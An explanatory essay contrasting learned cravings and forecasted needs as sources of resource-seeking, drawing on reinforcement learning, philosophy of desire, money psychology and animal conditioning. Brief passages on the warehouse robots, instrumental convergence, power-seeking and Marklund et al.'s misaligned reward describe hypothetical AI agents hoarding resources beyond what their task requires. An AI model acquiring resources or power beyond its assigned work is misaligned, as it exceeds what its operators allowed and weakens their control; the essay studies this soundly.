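# Learned cravings and forecasted needs as two routes to resource-seeking in agents

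## What are the two ways of coming to want a resource?

Resource-seeking means acquiring or keeping things that serve many purposes, such as money, energy, computing power, tools or access rights. People, animals and some artificial agents (programs or machines that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) do this for two broad reasons. The agent may have a learned craving, meaning that past reinforcement has made the resource attractive in itself, regardless of its later use. Or it may have a forecasted need, meaning that it predicts its goals will require the resource.

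Two warehouse robots might stockpile battery packs for different reasons. One, the collector, does it because its training reinforced collecting packs. The other, the planner, does it because it expects a ten-hour shift and each pack lasts two hours, so it will need five. At first, a supervisor watching them sees no difference. Then the supervisor tells both robots that the shift ends in an hour. The planner recalculates, finds that the pack already in its chassis is enough, and goes back to moving crates, while the collector picks up another pack.

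The two robots behaved alike until the announcement, which is why "resource-seeking" has to describe behaviour without implying a motive. The announcement distinguishes them because it removes the future use of the packs and changes little else. The test is imperfect, since a planner that doubts the supervisor or expects another long shift tomorrow would also keep collecting.

"Craving" and "need" are labels for motives, and neither implies that a robot feels anything. The same is true of "want" here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats a desire as a disposition to act, and a common refinement makes it a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring the desired thing about. The refinement excludes tics, because a woman who tends to stutter does not thereby desire to stutter. By this standard, a robot wants the packs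 if it finds another aisle when the usual one is blocked, but not if its arm simply swings toward the shelf every morning. Some philosophers hold that desire also requires pleasure, and they can read "want" as shorthand for the disposition.

### Reward and value

Reinforcement is the strengthening of behaviour by its consequences. A rat presses a lever, food arrives, and the rat presses more often. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, and *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) identifies reinforcement learning as the machine learning method closest to it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its choices to collect more of a numerical reward. A stimulus can also come to strengthen behaviour because it has been paired with something already rewarding. If a click always comes just before the food, the rat may learn to work for the click, which has then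 become a conditioned reinforcer.

"Reward" can mean either the signal that training uses to strengthen behaviour or the score that a formal agent maximises by definition. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference matters because a robot trained with a reward signal does not necessarily pursue that signal.

Value is a different quantity from reward in either sense. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards:

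$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the sum runs to the end of the shift. Suppose the robots earn one point for each crate and nothing for anything else, so picking up a spare pack earns no reward. On a long shift, a spare gives a robot two more hours of work, or twenty crates, so it raises the value of the robot's state by twenty. With an hour left and a charged pack already installed, the spare adds no value. The difference comes only from the rewards the robot can expect later.

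### Means and ends

Philosophers make a related distinction between instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, and intrinsic value, which it has as an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this by asking why something is good, then why that further thing is good, until the answer has to be that it just is. The planner's chain runs from packs to working hours to crates and ends there, while the chain for an agent with a craving in the full sense ends at packs. Most of the philosophical debate is about what really is good, but the question about robots is only about what an agent treats as an end, and a robot can treat battery packs as an end even if they aren't good for anyone.

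The two kinds of wanting also arise differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, instrumental desires come from reasoning, conscious or not, that one thing would make another more likely. In a rational agent, they grow stronger as the underlying desire grows stronger or the means seems more useful. The planner fits this account well, because it stopped wanting a spare pack when the announcement cut the pack's usefulness to zero.

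The planner's interest in packs should vanish just as fast if crates stopped mattering. Psychologists use this idea in a test called outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes the final good worthless and then, before the subject can relearn anything, checks whether it still works for that good. The supervisor's announcement is a similar test, but it breaks the link between crates and packs while leaving the value of crates unchanged.

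A forecasted need does not depend on caring about crates in particular, since a robot that mopped floors or counted stock would also run out of power without packs. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful. A closely related idea is power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many possible goals.

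### Looking a value up and working it out

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan described two methods of valuing actions that they believe brains use side by side. In caching, the agent learns from experience a single number for the long-run worth of each action or situation, and consults that number when it has to choose. In tree search, the agent predicts the immediate consequences of each action, then the consequences of those, and adds up their value along each branch. Caching is called model-free and tree search is called model-based, where "model" means the agent's internal picture of how the world responds to its actions.

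Both methods have drawbacks. A tree grows quickly with depth. Three options at each of ten steps make 59,049 sequences to consider, and Daw and colleagues point out that deep search takes memory and time and is prone to error. Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, but the value is only a number. It doesn't record what the good outcome was or why the action led to it, so new information about the outcome can't change it directly.

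Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set out two conditions for goal-directed behaviour, the psychological counterpart of model-based choice. The behaviour has to reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the agent has to want that outcome when it chooses. The planner meets both conditions, but a habit meets neither because it was learned through past reinforcement and does not depend on the outcome's current value.

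In the two robots described so far, learned craving corresponds to model-free choice and forecasted need to model-based choice. This correspondence fails when a resource's attraction involves more than a stored number.

### Three grades of learned attraction

People say that a rat, a miser or a trained program has "come to want" a means for its own sake. The phrase covers at least three conditions, which differ in what would end them.

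The weakest is a cached value that new experience would correct. The collector has the number twenty stored against "pick up a pack", left over from long shifts. The announcement does not change that number because, as Dolan and Dayan explain, this kind of agent can acquire new cached values only through direct experience. Suppose that its learning rule moves the stored number halfway toward what actually followed, and that the packs it now picks up lead to no extra crates. The number drops to ten, then to five, and after five useless packs it is about 0.6. That is less than the one point a crate brings, so the collecting stops. The collector's goal has not changed. Only crates ever counted, and it had an outdated figure for what a pack contributes to them. Calling this a craving is a stretch, but a defensible one, because at the moment of choice the pack does attract the collector regardless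 of its future use. If the operator has switched learning off, the number stays at twenty, and the collecting looks as persistent from the outside as it would in any of the other conditions.

An agent is more deeply attracted to a resource when its goal, or the reward it computes internally, counts the resource as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that mix terminal goals, which people want as ends, with instrumental ones. They observe that designers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. Suppose the designer finds the collector slow to learn and adds a point for every pack. If the collector adopts this score as its own goal and can pick up a pack a minute, stockpiling earns sixty points an hour, even in the last hour of the shift, while moving crates earns ten. More experience will not help,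 because the robot has made no mistake that experience could reveal.

Such a robot may also be an excellent planner. It can hear the announcement, believe it, and compute the route that passes the most packs in the time remaining. The pairing fails here because "model-based" describes how an agent chooses, and an agent can plan far ahead to get something it craves. Calling it a craving means that the agent's chain of reasons stops there, at an end that reinforcement gave it.

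The designer's score also need not be the robot's own goal. Training that rewards packs might produce a robot that wants packs as an end, one that has a high cached value for them, or one that follows a fixed routine and wants nothing. Knowing the reward function used in training is not enough to tell which.

The strongest case is a drive that persists after its original use has gone. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) gives the classic description. A sailor may first love the sea because it earns him a living, then long for it more than ever years later, when he is a wealthy banker and no longer needs it for income. Allport called the surviving bond between such a motive and its origin "historical, not functional", and he thought that most adult motives were of this kind. To test the collector robot for such a drive, the warehouse could install a powered floor, so that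 packs no longer run anything, and the designer could delete the bonus. The robot would then work for weeks with its learning switched on. If it still hoarded packs, its drive would rest neither on their usefulness nor on the reward that created it.

With a functionally autonomous drive, an agent seeks the resource as an end, but the drive must also have begun as a means and then outlasted whatever supported it. A robot that has valued packs as an end from its first day does not have such a drive, even if packs are also useful to it.

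Allport reported an objection from the psychologist William McDougall. If means become drives through use, the most practised habits should be the strongest drives, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for its own sake. Allport accepted the point and narrowed his claim to skills still being learned and interests that can never be completed. Once a skill is perfected, he answered, it goes back to being a means. Building a stockpile seems to qualify as an interest that can never be completed, since more can always be added. But this extends Allport's argument, which was about human personalities rather than simple reward learners.

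Keeping the grades separate guards against inferring too much from persistence. If an agent keeps working for ten minutes after the payoff has become worthless, that shows at most that it has a cached value that hasn't been updated yet. Much stronger evidence is needed to show that the agent has acquired a new end, let alone one that would survive the loss of everything that produced it.

### Useful habits and mixed motives

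A habit can be useful without a forecast. If every shift does last ten hours, the collector's stored value of twenty is correct, and the collector gathers the same packs as the planner with far less computation. Daw and colleagues argue that an agent should rely on whichever method is more certain at the time. Search makes better use of scarce experience, so it works better early in training. After long practice in a stable setting, a stored value can be more reliable for judging an action several steps away from its reward, because looking it up avoids the errors that build up in a long calculation.

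In *Utilitarianism*, Mill describes how money can begin as a means and become an end. He also notes that people can carry out a purpose from habit when they no longer desire its object. He considered such habits worth cultivating because they make conduct reliable when feeling wavers. A robot that collects packs out of habit may therefore be acting from neither a learned craving nor a forecasted need, and still be doing what its owner would wish.

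An agent can also have both motives at once. To desire something intrinsically is to desire it at least partly for its own sake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep. An agent can also combine the two methods of choice. Dolan and Dayan describe a two-stage choice task in which a blend of model-free and model-based predictions best explained people's decisions, with wide variation from person to person. They also discuss the possibility that the model-based system trains the model-free one. A planner that simulated long shifts overnight and stored the results would reach for packs the next morning without simulating anything, because its forecasted need would have become a cached value.

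A robot might gather eight packs, five because it expects a long shift and three more because it also values packs for their own sake. If it is then told that the shift ends in an hour, it loses its reason for gathering the five but keeps its reason for the other three. It would probably collect fewer packs without stopping altogether, and the size of the drop would roughly show how much of the stockpile was due to the forecast.

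## Why do people want money beyond what it can buy?

Mill thought that when people come to want money as an end rather than a means, it becomes part of their happiness, as music or health does for others. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel pictured money at the centre of the miser's world, with a road leading to it from every other good. He thought that explaining the miser's pleasure by the goods money can buy would misunderstand it. Allport's concept of functional autonomy would also cover a love of money that continues after a person has lost interest in the comforts it buys.

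These accounts describe a change in some people, but they don't explain why money causes it so readily or whether it affects anyone besides misers. The economic psychologists Lea and Webley (2006) took up both questions in *Money as tool, money as drug*. The journal published the article with a reply and more than twenty commentaries, many of them hostile.

### A strong motive with no obvious ancestry

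According to Lea and Webley, most strong human motives steer people towards things that matter for survival or reproduction, and also exist in other species, at least in simpler forms. Hunger and the desire for company meet both conditions, but the desire for money meets neither. It has no obvious parallel in other animals, and money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced an instinct for it. Yet people who grow up without money soon start using it when they move to a society that has it.

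The commentator Furnham doubted that the motive is strong, citing workplace research suggesting that money prevents dissatisfaction more than it motivates. Lea and Webley replied by citing a 1953 experiment in which Schwab asked patients to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They lasted about 45 seconds, and 75 with strong urging and, in some cases, hypnosis. When he offered them five dollars to beat their record, they averaged 110 seconds. Money can therefore motivate people strongly, but the experiment doesn't show why, since the patients may have wanted the five dollars for what it could buy.

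The obvious explanation, which Lea and Webley call Tool Theory, is that people want money only because they can exchange it for goods and services, and only to the extent that they can. Like money, newspapers and bricks are new in evolutionary terms, but it isn't puzzling that people want them, because information and shelter have always been useful. Tool Theory can also cover uses of money other than shopping, such as displaying status.

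According to Lea and Webley's Drug Theory, money is sometimes a "functionless motivator", meaning something that sets off a response without bringing the benefit for which the response evolved. They reach this idea by widening the word "drug" in steps. Morphine acts on receptors that evolved to respond to the body's own chemicals. Saccharin tastes like sugar but provides no nourishment. Male grayling butterflies will chase a cardboard disk as if it were a female. A novel can make a reader cry over someone who never existed, though this effect depends on understanding the words. Lea and Webley propose that money imitates two natural incentives, trade and play with small objects, but they regard this as the most speculative part of their argument. They also accept Tool Theory, because they think that money works as both tool and drug, and that it might never have become such an efficient tool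 without its appeal as a drug.

Lea and Webley's categories of drug and tool correspond poorly to learned cravings and forecasted needs. They call a drug "functionless" in an evolutionary sense, and it need not involve learning, since nobody has to be trained to enjoy saccharin. They also count some learned attractions as drugs, including functional autonomy and the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of money as a conditioned reinforcer. People can use a tool without foresight. A commuter who taps a bank card at the station gate every morning is using money as a tool, but may be acting from pure habit. Another commentator, Sanabria, pointed out that people can also use money to buy crack cocaine, which makes it a tool for getting a drug. Evidence against Tool Theory is therefore not automatically evidence of a learned craving.

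### Coins, prices, gifts and brain scans

In 1947, the psychologists Bruner and Goodman found that children overestimate the size of coins relative to similar objects. After a decade of inflation had reduced what British coins could buy, Lea found that people remembered them as larger under their pre-decimal names than under their decimal names, though the coins were identical. Lea and Webley conclude that money's value interferes with perception, and they see no obvious way for Tool Theory to account for this. The evidence is weak, though, because it concerns how big money looks, not how much people want it. In the British case, remembered size also followed purchasing power, which is what makes money useful as a tool. The finding is also hard for Drug Theory to explain. Ainslie, a psychiatrist, asked in his commentary why an instinct for trade or play should make a coin look bigger.

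Money illusion is the tendency to respond to the amount of money and not only to what it will buy. A worker whose pay rises by 2% while prices rise by 4% has become poorer but may feel better off. Lea and Webley cite experiments and surveys that found the illusion among consumers, investors and small firms. They argue that even a partial gap between money's appeal and its purchasing power rules out a pure Tool Theory, in which money attracts people exactly as far as it can buy things. They are right about that strict version, but the illusion is much weaker evidence against the looser claim that people want money for the sake of what it buys. Shafir and colleagues, whom Lea and Webley cite, trace the illusion to people's difficulty in considering money's face value and its purchasing power at once. If they are right, people can misjudge what money will buy and still want it only for what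 it buys.

Old currency comes closer to testing the motive, because the notes stay the same while their use disappears. Lea and Webley acknowledge that people usually lose interest in a collapsed currency very quickly, as Tool Theory predicts. Romanowich and colleagues illustrated this with a 1923 photograph of a German woman using a pile of marks as kindling. Lea and Webley put more weight on the exceptions, such as anecdotes of people who keep worthless notes, and the British press's hostility when a coin replaced the pound note in 1983. But keeping a few old notes is different from working to get more of them. Distrust of a new coin can also be practical, since a coin is useful only if other people and machines accept it. Lea and Webley cite an entirely practical explanation of why Americans rejected the Susan B. Anthony dollar coin of 1979. They also see a sign of attachment to money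 in general in countries with high inflation, where people who have lost interest in the local currency remain keen to get dollars, but someone who cared only about buying things would also want dollars. Overall, how people treat old currency supports Tool Theory more than it undermines it.

Lea and Webley argue that if money were only a tool, it would make the best gift, because the recipient could buy exactly what they wanted. Yet young adults in Britain thought it inappropriate to give money to their mothers, and people often find a book token more acceptable than cash, even though it has a precise monetary value. The rules vary by culture, and in Ghana a gift of money can show respect. These restrictions are good evidence that money carries social meaning, but poor evidence of a craving, because they concern occasions when people avoid money, and a craving should make them keener to receive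 it. In his commentary, the psychologist Booth explained the restrictions more simply, saying that people expect a gift to suit the person who receives it and that cash suggests a lack of empathy.

Brain scans give more direct evidence. In a 2004 study by McClure and colleagues, the prospect of immediate money activated brain areas linked to immediate reward, even though the money came as tokens for an online bookshop and any book was still days away. Lea and Webley say this is the opposite of what Tool Theory would predict. It does suggest that receiving money is rewarding in itself, but the brain's immediate response to a token can still depend on the token's later use. Kemp and Grace noted in their commentary that single dopamine neurons, brain cells involved in reward, respond to a signal that predicts a reward much as they respond to the reward itself. The response to the tokens might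 soon fade if the bookshop closed for good, and a scan taken while the shop is open can't show whether it would.

Markman and colleagues ran their own experiment with German students who smoked. After a long lecture, the experimenters kept half of the students in the classroom and gave them coffee, which stimulated their need to smoke. They took the others outside and encouraged them to smoke with their coffee. Each student could then buy raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs each. The prize was three cartons of cigarettes for some students and about the same value in cash for others. The draw was a week away, so neither prize could satisfy the present urge. Students who needed a cigarette were slightly more likely than those who had just smoked to buy tickets for the cigarettes, but they rarely bought tickets for the cash, while those who had just smoked bought them reasonably often.

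If people valued money only for what it buys, cash should have become more attractive along with the cigarettes. The result contradicts Tool Theory in an unexpected way, since the students wanted money too little. The urge to smoke apparently stopped them from seeing it as a way to get cigarettes. Markman and colleagues count this as support for Drug Theory, arguing that the students treated cash as one specific good among others. But it doesn't support the idea that people have come to pursue money for its own sake.

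Lea and Webley admit that a critic could call their evidence a mix of marginal effects with different explanations. The criticism seems fair, as most of the items involve misjudging money or avoiding it. Misers would be much better evidence of wanting money for itself, but the philosophers Ross and Spurrett objected that true miserliness is extremely rare and that Lea and Webley cite no figures for how common it is. Lea and Webley agreed in their reply that misers are unusual.

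### Air miles, prizes and scarcity

Kemp and Grace tried to derive a prediction from the theory. Frequent-flyer points are a near-money, a currency that buys only a few things. They feel much like money but are far less useful, so if money is partly a drug, people should overvalue points even more than they overvalue cash. In one British study, people would pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth between £7 and £12. In New Zealand, the median offer for 1,000 airline points was NZ$50, though their real cost was NZ$12.50 based on cheap tickets, or NZ$3.61 by the airline's estimate of its marginal cost. Members of frequent-flyer schemes offered more than non-members.

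In their reply, Lea and Webley welcomed this as a successful prediction. Kemp and Grace were more careful and said nobody had researched the question rigorously. Overpaying can have more ordinary causes. Many people don't know what a point is worth, and someone who is 100 miles short of a free flight has good reason to pay well over the average price for the last 100. That could also explain why members offered more. To rule out these causes, researchers would need to tell people the exchange rate and make sure no threshold was within reach.

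Ainslie argued that money has extra value because it serves as a prize. Pleasant emotions wear out if people indulge in them at will, so people tie them to events that are rare enough to stay exciting, such as a sporting victory or a lucky find. Winning money is a good occasion for feeling pleased because money is hard to get and, unlike goals that are merely difficult, also useful. He mentioned acquaintances who were tempted to drive farther for cheaper petrol than the savings justified, just for the sensation of winning. The drive wouldn't have appealed to them if it hadn't at least seemed to save money.

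In Ainslie's account, money's emotional value depends on its practical value. The account predicts that a currency that becomes useless will also lose its thrill after a lag, which fits what people do with old notes better than a permanent attachment would. Lea and Webley answered that Drug Theory becomes dangerously vague unless it names the instincts that money exploits. They also thought money makes a mediocre prize because it isn't scarce enough to be special.

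Ascoli and McCabe argued that food and opportunities for barter were both scarce for most of human evolution, and that people could not count on finding more later. It was therefore an advantage to want as much as possible whenever either was available, with no natural point of satisfaction. On this view, a person who keeps accumulating money may be following an evolved appetite that suited those uncertain conditions, without personally forecasting a need or having learned to crave money from experience. Lea and Webley called this a valuable extension of their argument.

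Ross and Spurrett raised the deepest objection, which is that the distinction between tools and drugs fits almost anything. Sex can be a drug, since most human sex is recreational, and alcohol can be a tool, since a drink in a bar may lead to children. Lea and Webley conceded that their distinction is a way of classifying theories and may be hard to falsify as such. They had already accepted in their article that a sufficiently elaborate Tool Theory could probably cover every finding. But they replied that a specific claim about which older motive money draws on can be tested. There is little direct evidence for their own candidates, trade and play.

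### Saving for a bad year

Many people who seem to have more money than they need are keeping it as insurance against uncertain future income or expenses. Economists call this precautionary saving. People save this way to meet a forecasted need, where the forecast covers a range of possible futures.

Suppose that a translator earns £40,000 this year and expects exactly the same next year. If she ignores interest and cares equally about both years, she has no reason to save. Now suppose that next year will bring either £20,000 or £60,000, with equal chances. Her expected income is still £40,000, but an extra pound would help her much more in the bad year than in the good one. If the benefit of an extra pound is inversely proportional to what she spends that year, her best level of saving, $s$, in thousands of pounds, satisfies

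$$\frac{1}{40-s}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{20+s}+\frac{1}{60+s}\right)$$

The left side is the benefit of spending one more pound now, and the right side is the expected benefit of keeping it. The solution is about 4.5, so she saves roughly £4,500 only because of the uncertainty. If the good year comes, she will have that money on top of £60,000, with no urgent use for it. Someone who first met her then might think she loved money for its own sake.

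The marketing researcher Dewitte argued in his commentary that money protects people from having to depend on others, so they might value it even when they have more than they can spend. He attributed this to an instinct for autonomy, though a person could reach the same conclusion by thinking ahead. Lea and Webley replied that autonomy is one of people's main goals in saving, but that its link with money is too indirect to be the origin of the motive. They also noted that most people save less than they intend or think desirable. This is hard to reconcile with a widespread craving to hold money, and it suggests that many people have too little saved even by their own forecasts.

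Precaution can become a habit. Kemp and Grace recalled experiments in which dogs learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock, then went on jumping vigorously long after the experimenters had switched the shocks off. They suggested that some people who overwork out of fear of poverty are similar. Because these people never stop working, they may never discover that the poverty they fear would not have come. They might describe their motive as prudence, and it might have started that way, but a secure pension would not necessarily change their behaviour.

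### Points that get in the way

To test whether people accumulate earnings even when they don't need a reserve, an experimenter has to control how they can use those earnings. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, has studied this question with colleagues in two sets of experiments.

The earlier set looked at how tokens affect choice. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines a medium as a token that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort, worthless in itself but tradable for something they want. In one experiment, summarised in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. The researchers then studied the effect of paying in points that students could trade for the ice cream. Suppose that the shorter task pays 60 points, which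 buy the vanilla, and the longer one pays 100, which buy the pistachio. A student who prefers vanilla should still choose the shorter task, because the points change nothing about the work or the ice cream, but 100 points looks better than 60.

In experiments, Hsee and colleagues found that adding a medium can change which option people choose, and identified three illusions behind the effect. The medium can make an option look more advantageous than it is, as in the ice-cream example. It can make an uncertain outcome look certain, as when a task always pays ten points but the points only buy a lottery ticket. It can also hide diminishing returns. If every hour of work earns ten points, the tenth hour looks as productive as the first, even when the extra points buy hardly anything.

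These results count against a Tool Theory in which people always value money by what it can buy. A learned craving isn't needed to explain them, since the students had no history with points that an experimenter had just invented. Years of experience with money and exam marks may have taught people that more is usually better, but the simplest explanation is that the students mistakenly compared the points instead of the ice cream they could get with them.

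### Chocolates that nobody can take home

Later experiments removed any future use for the earnings. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2013) asked whether people would give up leisure to earn more than they could use. In the first study, as described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), each participant sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. Pressing a button interrupted the music with an unpleasant noise like sawing wood, which stood in for work. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. Participants could then eat what they had earned. They knew from the start that they could not take leftovers with them, so they had no reason to save for later or for anyone else.

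High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. Low earners earned 2.5. At those rates, high earners pressed the button about 215 times, though about 85 presses would have earned everything they ate. Low earners pressed about 300 times, so high earners made only about 30% fewer presses despite earning six times as much chocolate per press. According to HuffPost, high earners predicted that they would eat 3.75 chocolates, slightly fewer than they did, so overestimating their appetite does not explain the surplus.

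Precautionary saving cannot easily explain this. A participant unsure of their appetite might sensibly earn one or two extra, but hardly six. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

That explanation differs from a craving for chocolates, and the second study helps to tell them apart. The rewards were jokes on a screen, and participants had three minutes to get through all the jokes they had earned. If they had earned too many, each joke vanished before they could enjoy it. The best number to earn averaged 6.6, but people who started work straight away earned 11.3. The researchers asked others to think first about how many they wanted to earn, and this group earned 6.9 and reported being significantly happier at the end. If participants had wanted many jokes for their own sake,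 thinking about the number first should not have reduced how many they earned by more than a third. It seems more likely that they had a sensible goal but did not think about it while they worked.

The study gives weaker evidence about where the tendency comes from. Outside the laboratory, people can save money and usually find some use for leftovers, so working until tired may be a habit that normally serves them well. Participants may have kept to it in the experiment, where it no longer made sense. If so, the surplus chocolates would reflect something close to a cached value, learned when extra earnings were worth having. Participants might also have pressed the button out of curiosity or boredom, or because they thought the experimenter expected it.

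Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the results might apply directly to real life, but that he was not claiming they do, and he hoped others would run field studies. Those will be harder to interpret, because real workers can save their wages, leave them to their children or enjoy the job. The design of the chocolate experiment ruled out saving and bequests, and the noise made enjoyment unlikely.

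## How does reinforcement make a means valuable in itself?

Hsee's participants may have kept earning chocolates out of a habit learned in situations where extra earnings were useful. Animal psychologists have a detailed account of how such learning could work, called conditioned reinforcement. Whatever regularly comes before a goal becomes attractive itself, so an animal ends up working for things that have never fed it or kept it warm.

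### How value spreads backwards

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, described this process with a pair of equations, which Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, later used to simulate how apes and ravens choose tools. In their model, an animal moves from one situation, or state, to the next. Each state $S$ has an inborn value $u(S)$, which evolution has fixed. Food has a high inborn value and injury a negative one, while a stick has none. Each state also has a learned value $w(S)$. When the animal passes from $S$ to the next state, $S'$, the learned value of $S$ changes by

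$$\Delta w(S)=\alpha\,\big[\,u(S')+w(S')-w(S)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the value of the next state, counting both its inborn and learned value, and the value stored for the state the animal just left. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the animal closes each time.

Suppose an ape picks up a tool, carries it to an apparatus and uses it to get food. The food has an inborn value of 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and the learned values of the tool and the apparatus both start at 0. On the first trial, the tool's value stays at 0 because the apparatus it leads to is still worth 0. The ape then gets the food, and the apparatus's value rises halfway to 10, reaching 5. On the second trial, the tool leads to an apparatus worth 5, so the tool's value rises to 2.5. After the third trial, the tool is worth 5. Suppose the food is then worthless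 from the fourth trial on.

| Trial | Value of the food | Learned value of the apparatus after the trial | Learned value of the tool after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.375 | 6.875 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.19 | 5.63 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.09 | 3.91 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.55 | 2.5 |

On the fourth trial the tool's value rises, even though the food it leads to is now worthless. The ape updates the tool's value when it reaches the apparatus, whose stored value is still 8.75, and only then discovers that the food is worthless. The tool's value starts to fall on the next trial and is still 2.5 after four worthless trials. A planner told of the change would set the tool's value to zero at once. The ape's delayed update could make it reach for the tool more eagerly just after the food loses its value, which an observer might mistake for a love of tools.

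The model's second equation applies the same correction to actions. Picking up the tool becomes more likely because it leads to the apparatus, which has acquired learned value. When Lind removed learned values from the model and let only inborn ones strengthen behaviour, the simulated animals never learned to choose the tool, because choosing it did not immediately lead to food.

Value can spread backwards only after the animal has found the reward, which may take a very long time by chance alone. Enquist and colleagues calculated that an animal with ten possible behaviours would need about 10,000 attempts to learn a particular sequence of four if every mistake sent it back to the start. Young chimpanzees learning to crack nuts with stones face roughly 100 million possible five-step sequences, but they sometimes steal an opened nut from their mothers. The open nut acquires value early, and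 this value can then spread back to the hammer stone and the unopened nut. In a simulation that included such thefts, and in which mistakes didn't always send the animal back to the start, a chimpanzee became proficient after about 1,500 attempts. Early in the simulation, the value of holding a nut fell because the chimpanzee couldn't yet open it.

### Temporal-difference learning

The rule is closely related to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. In its usual form, the method updates the estimated value of a state by

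$$\Delta V(s)=\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward received on the way to the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is the inborn value $u$ and $\gamma$ is 1, this is the same as the rule for the ape's tool.

The method is named for the difference between two predictions made at different times. Rothschild uses chess to explain why it is useful. A player learns only at the end whether a long series of moves has won or lost, but a program can learn to predict how promising each position is by using its own estimate from a little later in the game as the target. The final result corrects the last estimates, those correct the ones before them, and so on back to the opening.

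Enquist and colleagues show what the learned values approach if the animal explores enough, takes small enough steps and can tell the states apart. The value of each state comes to satisfy

$$w^*(S)=\sum_{S'}P(S,S')\,\big[\,u(S')+w^*(S')\,\big]$$

where $P(S,S')$ is the probability of moving from $S$ to $S'$. This is a Bellman equation, and its solution is the total reward that the animal can expect after $S$, the same quantity that a spare battery pack raised for the warehouse robots.

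Conditioned reinforcement makes the tool valuable "in itself" only in a limited sense. The ape can reach for it without thinking of food, and getting it can strengthen whatever the ape did beforehand. But the tool's inborn value remains zero, and its learned value is an estimate of the food to come. The ape acquires this estimate through learning and may be unable to forecast the food. Lind notes that models of this kind cannot mentally simulate different outcomes.

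When the estimate is wrong, it can lead an animal to act against its own goal. Enquist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cronin let pigeons peck either a red or a green light. Red led to a yellow light, then a blue one, then food. Green led to blue, then yellow, then nothing. Since food came right after blue, blue acquired value, and pecking green was the quickest way to see it. The pigeons pecked green about 90% of the time, so they usually went without food, even though food was still their goal. Enquist and colleagues reproduced this result by assuming that pigeons' memory is too poor to distinguish an early blue light from a late one, so they store a single value for both.

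### Poker chips and grapes

Tokens are the closest thing to money in animal experiments. At Yale, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that delivered one grape for each poker chip, according to a 1947 article in Natural History's *Pick from the Past*. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's 1936 report as evidence that chimpanzees can associate a token with the value of food and respond similarly to the token and the food.

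Some writers thought that the chimpanzees' chips worked as symbols and that using them required higher mental processes. To counter this view, Skinner conditioned a rat to behave similarly, according to an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*. The rat shows that operant conditioning is enough to produce the behaviour, but the chimpanzees may still have been doing something more, since a rat and an ape can do the same thing for different reasons.

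The 1947 article also describes an animal called Trader that sometimes offered worthless yellow chips, usually after eating a lot of its favourite food. The writer concluded that Trader enjoyed making a deal for its own sake. This would fit Lea and Webley's suspicion that money draws on an older interest in trade. But a full animal loses nothing by offering a worthless chip, and the fact that Trader gave chips away does little to suggest that it craved them.

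Unlike Wolfe's chips, which bought only grapes, money buys many things. Skinner used the term "generalised reinforcer" for a conditioned reinforcer that has been paired with several kinds of reward, and money is the usual example. Suppose that a chip buys food worth 10 half the time and a drink worth 6 the other half. Its learned value settles at around 8. If the food then becomes worthless, the chip's value falls towards 3 if the animal keeps buying both equally often, or towards 6 if it switches entirely to drinks. The chip is still useful in either case, so if an experimenter spoils only one of the things that a resource can buy, the animal will keep working for the resource whether or not it has a craving.

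### The raccoon that wouldn't let go

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals commercially, and by 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures. In one case, they tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. It quickly learned to pick up a coin for food. When the Brelands added the box, the raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together "in a most miserly fashion". The rubbing got worse over time, although it only delayed the food.

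The Brelands explained the raccoon's miserly behaviour by instinct, which does not require the coins to have become worth more to it than the food they bought. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which may help to remove the shell of a crayfish, and the coins had started to bring out the same movements. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", meaning that learned behaviour gradually gives way to the inborn behaviour that a species uses to get food.

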